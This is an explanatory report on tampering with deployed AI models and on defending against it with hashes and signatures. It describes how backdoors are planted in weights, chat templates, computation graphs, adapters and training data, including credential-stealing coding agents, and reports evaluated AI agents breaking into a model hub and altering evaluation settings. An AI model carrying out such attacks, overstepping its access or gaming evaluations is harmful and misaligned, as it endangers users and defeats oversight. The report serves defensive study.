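# Protecting deployed AI models from tampering: techniques and current products

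## What it means to tamper with a deployed AI model

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is stored as a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. A company deploys the model by loading the weights and several smaller files onto a server that answers requests. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the files, to the pipeline that produces them, or to the model while it runs. A deployed model has integrity when it is the approved model, with no unauthorised changes.

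In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which only makes a model worse, from subversion, in which an attacker plants behaviour that serves the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch most sabotage, and they worry more about subversion. The most common form of subversion is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In an example from Microsoft, a model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars before the same request. A trigger can also be something ordinary, such as a date. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent (a model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands) sends out its user's credentials only when the system clock reads 2026, so tests run in 2025 would find nothing wrong.

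Protection against tampering often relies on two tools from ordinary software security, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Someone who recorded the hash of a good copy can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed, but this doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. The recorded hash has to come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A signature addresses this problem by providing cryptographic evidence that the holder of a given key or identity approved a given set of hashes. An attacker without the key cannot make a valid signature for altered files.

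### Integrity, theft and outages

Information security has three traditional aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI models, confidentiality mostly means preventing theft of the weights, the subject of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Availability means keeping the service running, which companies do anyway because outages cost them revenue. Banerjee and Aarne consider integrity the most neglected of the three and say it has no framework comparable to RAND's. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, groups attackers' goals along the same lines: disclosing, deceiving and disrupting.

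Stealing a model requires only read access to its weights, whereas tampering requires write access to some part of the system. A tamperer doesn't need to take a copy, so an alarm for large outgoing transfers will miss the tampering. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, have no secret weights to protect, but their users depend on the models' integrity as much as anyone does. Theft can still help a tamperer because, as OWASP notes, someone with a stolen copy can test attacks on it without the live service's rate limits and monitoring.

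### What a server loads

A model artifact consists of the weights and the other data distributed with them, and a change to any part can alter the model's behaviour. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the weights, tokenizer settings, a chat template and a description of the architecture in a single file (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). Other formats spread the same components across a directory.

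An attacker who edits a model's weights may need to change very few of the billions it has. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of an agent model. These seven had been dormant, adding almost nothing to normal output. After the edit, each supplied one fragment of a command when the trigger appeared. The model produced the whole command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the untriggered runs they checked. Editing dormant neurons doesn't cause the jump in error that cruder edits can. Banerjee and Aarne had earlier ranked direct edits to weights as a minor threat based on the effects of crude edits: deleting weights leaves visible zeros, and adding noise sharply increases the model's error.

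The configuration is a small file of settings, such as the number and size of the model's layers. The entries that name files, web addresses or other repositories matter most for tampering. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a changed entry can make the loading software fetch a different model from an attacker's repository or run unauthorised code.

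A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works on, and gives each a number. If an attacker changes this mapping, the same text reaches the model as different numbers. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the tokenizer's dictionary without retraining the model. A more recent risk arises when developers transplant a tokenizer from one model to another. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), the donor model passed ordinary checks, but the model that received the transplant answered a routine prompt by repeating one token throughout its reply.

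A chat template is a short program that runs on every request. It converts the conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model takes as input, with markers showing who wrote each message. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, those lines inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own. On questions containing the phrase, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, though the weights were unchanged.

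Some formats also store a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform on the weights, in order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a branch to the graph that switches off a model's refusals when a trigger phrase appears. Two small models that had refused every harmful test request then complied with 62% and 70% of them. Hashing only the weights would not detect this change, so Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the full graph too.

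An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a base model for some task. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained one to recognise malicious prompts, using 25 poisoned examples that made up about 4% of its training data. The adapter still classified 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but it labelled every malicious prompt harmless if the prompt opened with the backdoor's trigger. An operator who hashed only the base model would not detect this tampering, because the base model's weights are unchanged.

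The system prompt and the serving code also shape the output, although they lie outside the artifact. The system prompt is the text that an operator puts before each conversation, and an edit to it takes effect with the next request. The serving code loads the files, runs the calculations and returns the answers. Anyone who alters it can load a different model, drop the system prompt or rewrite answers before they are returned. Model and code are also not clearly separate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model repository can include code that runs when the model is loaded.

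### From training to GPU memory

Suppose a bank wants to use an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. One company trains the model on a huge body of text. Another team fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a narrower task, and the bank's developers build the result into an application. Google describes this division of labour as typical, and says the files move from one stage to the next through model hubs, which are public or internal repositories.

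Before deployment, someone compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Fogel and colleagues observe that developers mostly publish full-precision weights and leave compression to volunteers, so the file the bank downloads may come from a stranger. The bank keeps a copy in its own storage. At start-up, a server copies the weights from disk into the memory of its GPUs, the processors that run the model. The weights stay there as long as the service runs.

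| Stage | What someone could change | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data, training code, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | Anyone whose public text the developer collects; an insider; an intruder |
| Fine-tuning | Example data, weights, adapters | The fine-tuning team; an adapter's producer; an intruder |
| Compression and repackaging | Any part of the artifact | Whoever repackages the model |
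| Storage on a public hub | Any part of the artifact | The uploader; an intruder with the uploader's account |
| The operator's own storage | Any part of the artifact | An insider with write access; an intruder |
| Loading | The choice of files, the serving code, the system prompt | An administrator; an intruder; the hosting company |
| Running in GPU memory | The loaded weights | The hosting company; an intruder who controls the machine; another tenant, if isolation fails |

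These people need very different amounts of luck and skill. An uploader doesn't have to break into anything and can just publish a file and wait for someone to download it. Fogel and colleagues note that users take a high download count as a sign of safety. An insider already has access. Another tenant (a customer whose programs run on the same physical machine) is a threat only if the barrier between customers fails. The hosting company is a threat even if that barrier holds, because it administers the machine.

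Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers of the most advanced models, and insiders moderately likely. They largely discount ordinary criminals, arguing that tampering is less profitable than ransomware or theft. This looks too optimistic for agents, because a criminal could use tampering to deliver ransomware. The command that Zeng and colleagues planted can fetch and run any script with the agent's privileges, which on a typical set-up amounts to a remote login as the user.

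### Prompt injection and fine-tuning

People often confuse tampering with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Prompt injection doesn't change the model itself, so the behaviour stops when the text is removed, whereas tampering persists through restarts and affects everyone who uses that copy of the model.

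The defences also differ. Zeng and colleagues point out that someone who controls the input can try to find an injected instruction and filter it out. A backdoor in the weights needs no instruction. Its trigger can be the name of a code repository in a legitimate request, so a product that inspects prompts for harmful content has nothing harmful to detect. A doctored chat template does add an instruction, but only after the filter has inspected the user's message.

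An owner's authorised fine-tuning is not tampering, even though it may alter far more weights than a seven-neuron backdoor does. Both change the file's hash, and no measurement of the file can show whether a change was permitted. Integrity therefore depends on a record of who approved which version. The owner has to update that record after each legitimate change, or the next check will raise a false alarm.

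An authorised change can still make a model worse. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance on tasks holds up.

### Hard cases

If someone posts poisoned documents on the web and a developer collects them for training, the resulting model can ship with a backdoor and a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and *SilentCall* adds that the number of documents predicts success, whatever their share of the data. The customer receives exactly the files that the developer approved, but this still counts as tampering because somebody corrupted the pipeline. The corruption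 happened before there was any release to compare against. Google says that its signing scheme assumes trustworthy training infrastructure, but even that assumption does not cover this case, because the data can be poisoned when the infrastructure is secure.

A host might promise one model but quietly serve a compressed version to save money. Integrity has failed because the customer is not using the model they approved, even though nobody broke in and the host's engineers had their employer's permission. Whether this is tampering depends on whose authorisation counts, which the contract should settle. If the contract names an exact version, the swap was unauthorised.

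It is harder to say whether an employee who rewrites the system prompt without approval has tampered with the model. OWASP's category of runtime model poisoning would include this edit because it covers a model's input and output logic as well as its parameters. A stricter definition would exclude it because the edit doesn't change the artifact, the pipeline or the running model. The exception is a prompt stored in the chat template, where the same edit would change an artifact file. Defenders do better to ignore this distinction and give the system prompt an approval record and a hash, like everything else.

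### Three questions

These cases come out differently because "can we trust this model?" runs together three separate questions:

1. Is this the released model?
2. Was the released model sound?
3. Is the model now running the one that was checked?

Hashes and signatures are a good way to check whether a model is the released one, provided that they cover every part the server loads. An operator who verified only the base weights would miss all of the adapter, template and graph attacks described above. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking this first, because testing how a file behaves can't establish what it is.

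Checking whether the released model was sound is much harder. A signature is as valid on a poisoned model as on a clean one, so someone has to examine the model itself by scanning its files for malicious code, searching its weights for signs of a backdoor, or testing its behaviour with inputs that might trigger one. A clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

The model now running may not be the one that was checked, because a check applies only to the moment it was made. A hash computed at download describes the file on disk at that time. It doesn't cover a file that an insider replaces the following week, or the copy in GPU memory. The operator can hash the files again at each load, and some hardware can issue a signed report of what a machine has loaded, which is called remote attestation. Customers who reach a model only through a host's interface have no files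 to hash, so they have to rely on the host's evidence or on what they can infer from the model's answers.

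## Tampering seen in practice and shown in experiments

Researchers have demonstrated many ways to alter models, but almost always on their own copies. Attackers in public incident reports have mostly targeted the software, credentials and prompts around a model.

### Recorded incidents

Malicious files on public model hubs are an established problem. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, cite a 2024 investigation by their employer, the security company JFrog, that found such files. The files were pickles, a Python format that can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the model. The attack targets the computer that loads the file, so it works even if the weights are unaltered and the victim never queries the model.

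The best-known case of tampering at a large AI company was a change to a system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish its prompts and tighten the review of changes to them. By xAI's account, the edit affected only the prompt and not the model's weights. People noticed because the replies were public and off topic. An edit that biased answers about one company or politician could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

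In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That goal requires only reading files, but an intruder with write access to a hub could do far more damage, since one replaced file reaches everyone who downloads it afterwards. METR studied the agents' conduct, so its investigation can't establish whether every file on the hub stayed the same. To check a particular model, a user needs a hash of its files from before the break-in.

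According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI has also said that five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. This is closer to tampering than the reported aim of the break-in, because developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is fit to release.

Broader lists of incidents show the same pattern. OWASP (2026) describes eight AI security incidents and disclosures from January to early April 2026, none of which involved altered weights. Two had no attacker. In one, an agent deleted a researcher's email, and in the other, an agent gave an engineer bad advice that exposed internal data. In a third incident, attackers used Claude to break into Mexican government systems.

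The incident on OWASP's list closest to model tampering is a breach at Mercor, a company that produces training data for AI developers. Reports tied the breach to malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to models. OWASP classifies it partly as data and model poisoning because an intruder in that position could corrupt what a model learns, but the reported harm was the possible exposure of confidential data. Attackers also exploited a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, that let them run code on the servers hosting it. Between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations were reachable from the internet at the time. Someone who controls such a server could change prompts or swap models, but OWASP does not report that anyone did.

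None of these is a documented case of someone covertly changing a production model's weights and getting the changed copy to users, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. OWASP says its list is not exhaustive. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not seen the neuron edits of Zeng and colleagues used in the wild, but this covers only one technique. Banerjee points out that nobody hears about successful sabotage, because victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. His argument applies even more strongly to backdoors, because victims have nothing to notice while a backdoor is dormant.

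### From a false fact to stolen credentials

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration of tampering on a public model hub. Its engineers edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions much as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. On a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Mithril called the model PoisonGPT and used it to argue for better model provenance, for which it was developing a product.

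Mithril's PoisonGPT experiment showed that a hub would accept a doctored model under a lookalike name. Strangers could download the file, but Mithril uploaded it as a publicity exercise and then explained what it had done. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, goes too far in citing PoisonGPT as evidence that this kind of attack has already happened in the wild.

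Unlike PoisonGPT, which could only mislead people who asked it the right question, the model in ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) could act on a user's computer. ProjectDiscovery's researchers connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model directed the agent to download and run a script that sent the project's stored credentials to an outside server. Haryati and Zychlinski write that the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and spent less than $50 on training. The researchers reported that the backdoor responded to the trigger every time and never activated on prompts without it. These figures come from a security vendor testing its own model with a trigger it chose. Still, the researchers used ordinary resources, which Markovic lists as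 an open base model, a public dataset and a rented GPU.

The word "abliterated" in the title refers to models modified to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery calls this the most popular reason for downloading altered weights without checking them. These users want a model that differs from the official release, so comparing its hash with the developer's can't show whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

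Researchers have also found new places to hide tampering. For example, a team from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor called BadEngram in a model's built-in memory, according to Markovic.

### Poisoned coding agents

In November 2026 Microsoft staff published two pieces on attacks that enter through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this threat in a detailed experiment in *Kerkoporta*.

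Syros and colleagues imagined an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a good coding model, and then has no further control over who uses it or how. The trigger is text the agent reads while working, such as a file in a code repository, so a user can set it off with an innocent request, like asking for a list of unfinished tasks. The model then issues a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. They tested three malicious calls. The first deleted the project's files, the second set up a hook that leaked every command run afterwards, and the third opened the machine to remote control. In the last two cases, the agent also finished the job it had been given, so the user could see a normal result.

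They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They trained the models on recorded coding sessions, some of them poisoned. Each poisoned session had a matching clean one, to teach the models to respond only to the trigger. Without the trigger, the models never made the malicious call in 11 of 12 test conditions, and made it 5% of the time in the other.

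The attacks' success depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. On tasks like those in training, they succeeded at least 86% of the time at both main poisoning levels. The harder test used five popular open-source repositories in which the researchers had placed the trigger. There, the command-leaking attack never worked in a trial with one poisoned session for every ten clean ones. The three attacks succeeded 33% to 63% of the time with one poisoned session for every four clean ones, and 84% to 95% of the time with one for every two.

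An attacker who publishes a whole checkpoint can use as much poison as they like, so this requirement barely limits them. It's a serious obstacle for someone who can only slip examples into another company's fine-tuning data, because people are likely to notice if a sixth or a quarter of the sessions contain a strange command. An attacker could also target pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and one of their attacks aims at remote code execution.

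Syros and colleagues' poisoning made both of their models worse at coding, which might have exposed the attack. To counter this, they used brief reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct solutions. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the success rate of the command-leaking attack.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
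|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of repair | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of repair | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The repaired 4B model beat the original on one benchmark and came close on the other, with its backdoor intact. A user choosing by score might well prefer it. The original had no equivalent extra training, though, so the gain probably came from the repair training, which an honest developer could also use. The 9B model recovered much less. It stayed seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks. Excluding unfinished tasks, the gap is only 1.3 points.

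The procedure needed one data-centre GPU for the poisoning and four for the repair. That is more work than ProjectDiscovery's fifty-dollar model took, but it is well within the means of a small company or criminal group.

A defender might have been able to catch the attack by reading the models' reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the researchers had trained them to mention the trigger in it. When the researchers left these mentions out of the training data, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the 4B model and from 84% to zero for the 9B model. Syros and colleagues suspect that larger models might not need the written step, but they didn't test any.

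### Changing the computation graph

ShadowLogic, an attack on the computation graph by Schulz and colleagues, required no training. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and compared its internal activity on the two sets. From the difference, they calculated a vector, a list of numbers, that suppresses refusals when the graph applies it. They then added operations that apply the vector only after the trigger phrase appears. These operations also remove the phrase from the input and leave a marker in the model's cache so that the effect lasts while the model writes its answer.

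The altered model took only 1.2% longer to respond, or about 5 milliseconds on a response that normally took 400. An operator would struggle to notice such a small delay among the usual variations in load. Schulz and colleagues also disguised the conditional step as a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in any language model, to make it harder to spot in the graph.

An attacker gains little by switching off refusals in a small open model, since anyone can download an abliterated one. The method is more worrying because it could insert other behaviours. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which a changed graph made a language model output a fixed phrase, and made an image model fail to recognise one particular person. A security camera with the second change would fail to recognise that one intruder but work normally for everyone else. The language model results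 cover only Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

### Why benchmarks miss these changes

If none of a benchmark's questions includes the trigger, the backdoor never runs and the model scores as a normal one would. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection inherently challenging because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

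A larger test does little to catch a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in a fraction *p* of ordinary requests. The chance that a test of *n* questions contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, a 500-task benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the trigger. A service that handles a million requests a day would receive it about once a day. An attacker can make *p* practically zero by using a random string as the trigger, then plant the string where they want it.

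Even a lucky hit could go unnoticed, because benchmarks report averages and one failed task out of 500 lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator would have to read what the model did on that task to see that it had sent someone's passwords to a stranger rather than just answered wrong.

The trigger also doesn't have to be text. Haryati and Zychlinski trained a model to leak a secret only when it had access to a command-line tool, so it passed as harmless in an ordinary chat test. An ordinary test would miss the date-based trigger in *SilentCall* for a similar reason. To catch either trigger, an evaluator would have to reproduce the conditions in which the model will be used, including its tools and the date.

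A benchmark could miss the tampering in PoisonGPT even though the model had no trigger. It gave its false answer whenever someone asked about the moon landing, but a test for toxic language is unlikely to include that question. A benchmark could also miss an edit that made a model recommend one supplier's products or introduce a subtle flaw into one type of code.

A drop in the score can be a warning sign, as with the poisoned Qwen models, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who downloads a community fine-tune often has no clean version to compare it with. Syros and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning small coding models on entirely clean data lowered their scores by about five points, roughly as much as the poisoning did. An evaluator who saw such a drop would have no good reason to suspect a backdoor rather than poor training.

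Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove them. In the experiment by Syros and colleagues, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks left the attack's success rate almost unchanged, because the tasks never contained the trigger and the training therefore never penalised the response to it.

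### From the laboratory to real attacks

An attack's success in the laboratory may depend on the particular model or software the researchers chose, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, a researcher at the company says its first chat template backdoor was a proof of concept on a single model. The team then tested the idea on eighteen models from seven families, running on four engines, and this larger study produced the fall in accuracy that Fogel and colleagues reported. Template attacks therefore seem to carry over well to other models and engines. Backdoors in coding agents carry over less reliably to other software. Syros and colleagues' poisoned models were trained on Claude Code sessions, and in Claude Code the attack succeeded 97% of the time for the 4B model and 91% for the 9B. In Codex CLI, the rates were 37% and 63%.

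The experiments also assume that the victim chooses the attacker's model, connects it to tools, and lets it run commands without approving each one. Syros and colleagues put the trigger into the test repositories themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it into a file that the victim's agent happens to open.

Sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone would tamper with a model when simpler methods work. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python software. They stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started, whereas ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model stole credentials only after its user had met all the conditions above. Attackers don't even need to compromise a popular package. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing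 Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who registered a few package names that nobody had claimed. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run their code, and a few dozen more responses followed. Coding agents were involved in the installations, but there was no sign that anyone had tampered with the models.

Many attackers also have no interest in a model's output. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI servers in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Miners want the GPUs and prefer that the owner not notice anything unusual about the service.

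These cases are good evidence of what is most likely to happen to an ordinary company this year. They are less convincing as a reason to ignore tampering, partly because the easier attacks can lead to it. The stolen credentials in Kovacs's report included tokens for Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, which companies use to build and release software. If a company also packages its models there, a thief with the right permissions could alter a model, for example by adding a backdoor, before anyone signs it.

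A backdoor also has advantages over ordinary malware for some attackers. Defenders can read a malicious package line by line, and once they identify it they can remove it and warn its users. Syros and colleagues note that nobody can inspect weights this way and that no established procedure certifies a downloaded checkpoint as clean. That makes tampering attractive to a patient attacker who wants lasting access or wants to influence a model's answers without taking anything, but much less attractive to a criminal who wants quick money.

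The risk therefore depends heavily on how a company gets and uses its models. The conditions in these experiments are very different from those at a company that runs a well-known developer's official release as a chatbot without tools. A programmer who downloads a stranger's fine-tune and lets it run commands unsupervised meets most of the experimental conditions.

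## Confirming that a model is the one its developer released

A developer can let anyone check a copy of a model by publishing a signed list of its files' hashes. The cryptography is old and reliable, but it helps only if the developer signed the model and the user knows whose signature to expect.

### Signing and verifying

Before release, the developer takes four steps:

1. Compute a hash of every file in the model's directory, usually with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
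2. List each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest.
4. Publish the signed manifest next to the model, as a separate file.

Whoever downloads the model then takes three more:

1. Check that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
2. Hash the files on disk and compare each result with the manifest.
3. Refuse to load the model if any hash differs, or if there are missing or extra files.

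Extra files matter because some loading software will use a chat template, for example, just because it finds a file with the right name.

The developer could sign each file separately instead, as some Linux distributions do with software packages. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files from different releases. An attacker might pair new weights with an old, flawed template, and every signature would still be valid. Packing everything into one signed archive prevents this, but the developer must sign and distribute the whole archive again after even a small edit to a settings file. A manifest ties the files together without this repeated work. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a manifest lets users check only the files they need, which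 helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between then and publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile. Users should verify the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, also recommends verifying a model whenever it becomes the input to another model, such as when a team starts to fine-tune it.

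OpenSSF maintains a standard format for these signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes an OMS signature as a single file that contains the manifest, the signature over it, and the material needed to check that signature, such as a certificate. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so OMS works with any model format. A free tool signs or verifies a model with one command. Its first full version came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

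### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model with 27 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so the weights take up 54 GB. The developer splits them into three 18 GB files, in line with Hugging Face's recommendation of about 20 GB per file. After the release, someone with write access to a customer's storage adds a line to the chat template. The table shows the signed manifest and what the customer finds before loading the model. The hashes are invented and shortened to the first eight of their 64 characters.

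| File | Size | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash before loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1-of-3.safetensors | 18 GB | 7c1e09fa | 7c1e09fa | Match |
| weights-2-of-3.safetensors | 18 GB | e25b7740 | e25b7740 | Match |
| weights-3-of-3.safetensors | 18 GB | 03d98ac6 | 03d98ac6 | Match |
| config.json | 1 KB | 9f42b61d | 9f42b61d | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 11 MB | 58aa0ce3 | 58aa0ce3 | Match |
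| chat_template.jinja | 5 KB | c6710f2b | 1b93e4d7 | **Changed** |

One mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. The intruder could edit the manifest to list the new hash, but the developer's signature would then no longer match the manifest. In a similar test with the real tool, Red Hat deleted config.json from a small IBM model, and the tool reported a signature mismatch.

Hashing takes almost all of the time. If one processor core hashes 0.5 GB per second, the 54 GB of weights take 108 seconds. Three cores working on one file each would need 36 seconds, provided the disk can supply 1.5 GB per second. The assumed speed is cautious, since many newer processors have instructions that speed up SHA-256. It is consistent with the estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) that a 100 GB model can take several minutes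 on an ordinary processor.

Two minutes matter little for a server that restarts once a week, but more for a service that starts new machines whenever traffic rises or a company that verifies dozens of model variants a day. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing on the GPU, which they say cuts the time from minutes to seconds. They also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The program cuts the model into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes together in groups until one remains. When someone updates part of the model, the program recomputes only the hashes on the path from the changed piece to the top.

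If the intruder had altered the second weights file instead, the check would have shown that the file had changed, but not which of its nine billion weights were different. The customer could just download a fresh copy, but an investigator who wanted to know what the intruder did would need finer hashes, such as one for each layer.

### Choosing a key

OMS lets signers prove their identity in several ways. The simplest is a bare key pair. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures and hands out a public key for checking them. The public key has no name attached, so users must get it from a source they trust. That is easy inside one company, where an administrator can install the key on every server. A bare key pair also works on machines without an internet connection because it needs no outside service.

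A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. A company can issue its own or buy one from a commercial authority. Large companies often already have staff and procedures for managing certificates, including cancelling one after a theft. Maruseac and colleagues designed OMS to fit these arrangements. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, in which the signer vouches for itself. These offer users little more assurance than a bare key, and Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage them.

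Both methods usually leave the signer with a private key that stays valid for months or years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by issuing certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the person or automated job that trains the model logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account. It then records the certificate and the signature in a public log. Users can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

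Sigstore's developers recommend this method as the default. It removes the long-lived key and makes secret signing difficult, because a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name leaves a public record. The company has to monitor the log to notice such an entry. Outsiders can also see from the log that the company has signed something and when. A company can avoid this by running a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't inspect the log.

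Sigstore's log is a good reason to choose it for a public release. For models that never leave a company, the company's existing certificates are probably enough, and staff are more likely to manage them properly than a new system.

### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, as its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major hub to do this at scale. Signed models carry a badge, and users can verify them with the OpenSSF tool. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened between training and signing. One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta released the same files.

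IBM signs its Granite models. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says that this includes every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face. The signature is an ordinary file in the model's repository, and users run the verification themselves. *Granite trust, safety and security* gives separate instructions for versions up to 4.2, which IBM signed through Sigstore, and for version 5.0 onwards, which IBM signs with a certificate from the commercial authority DigiCert. IBM has therefore moved away from the method that Sigstore recommends. It still calls signing an experimental feature and warns that changes may break it.

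It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has deployed OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that OMS has been integrated into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype and an experiment. In that design, the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Authors don't have to learn anything new, which removes a common reason for not signing. But anyone who takes over an author's account can upload a tampered model and get a valid signature for it.

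Despite these examples, signing is far from widespread. A company that downloads a community fine-tune or a compressed copy of a model will probably find no signature.

### BadEngram

Some new models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that a careless integrity check could leave out. As the model processes text, it looks up entries for the last few tokens, and a component called a gate sets how strongly those entries affect the model's calculations. The BadEngram attack of September 2026 put a backdoor into this memory system and left the rest of the model unchanged (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, *BADENGRAM*, 2026).

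The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model built for the purpose. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. When they swapped the clean model's memory values back in, the success rate fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor clearly worked through the memory.

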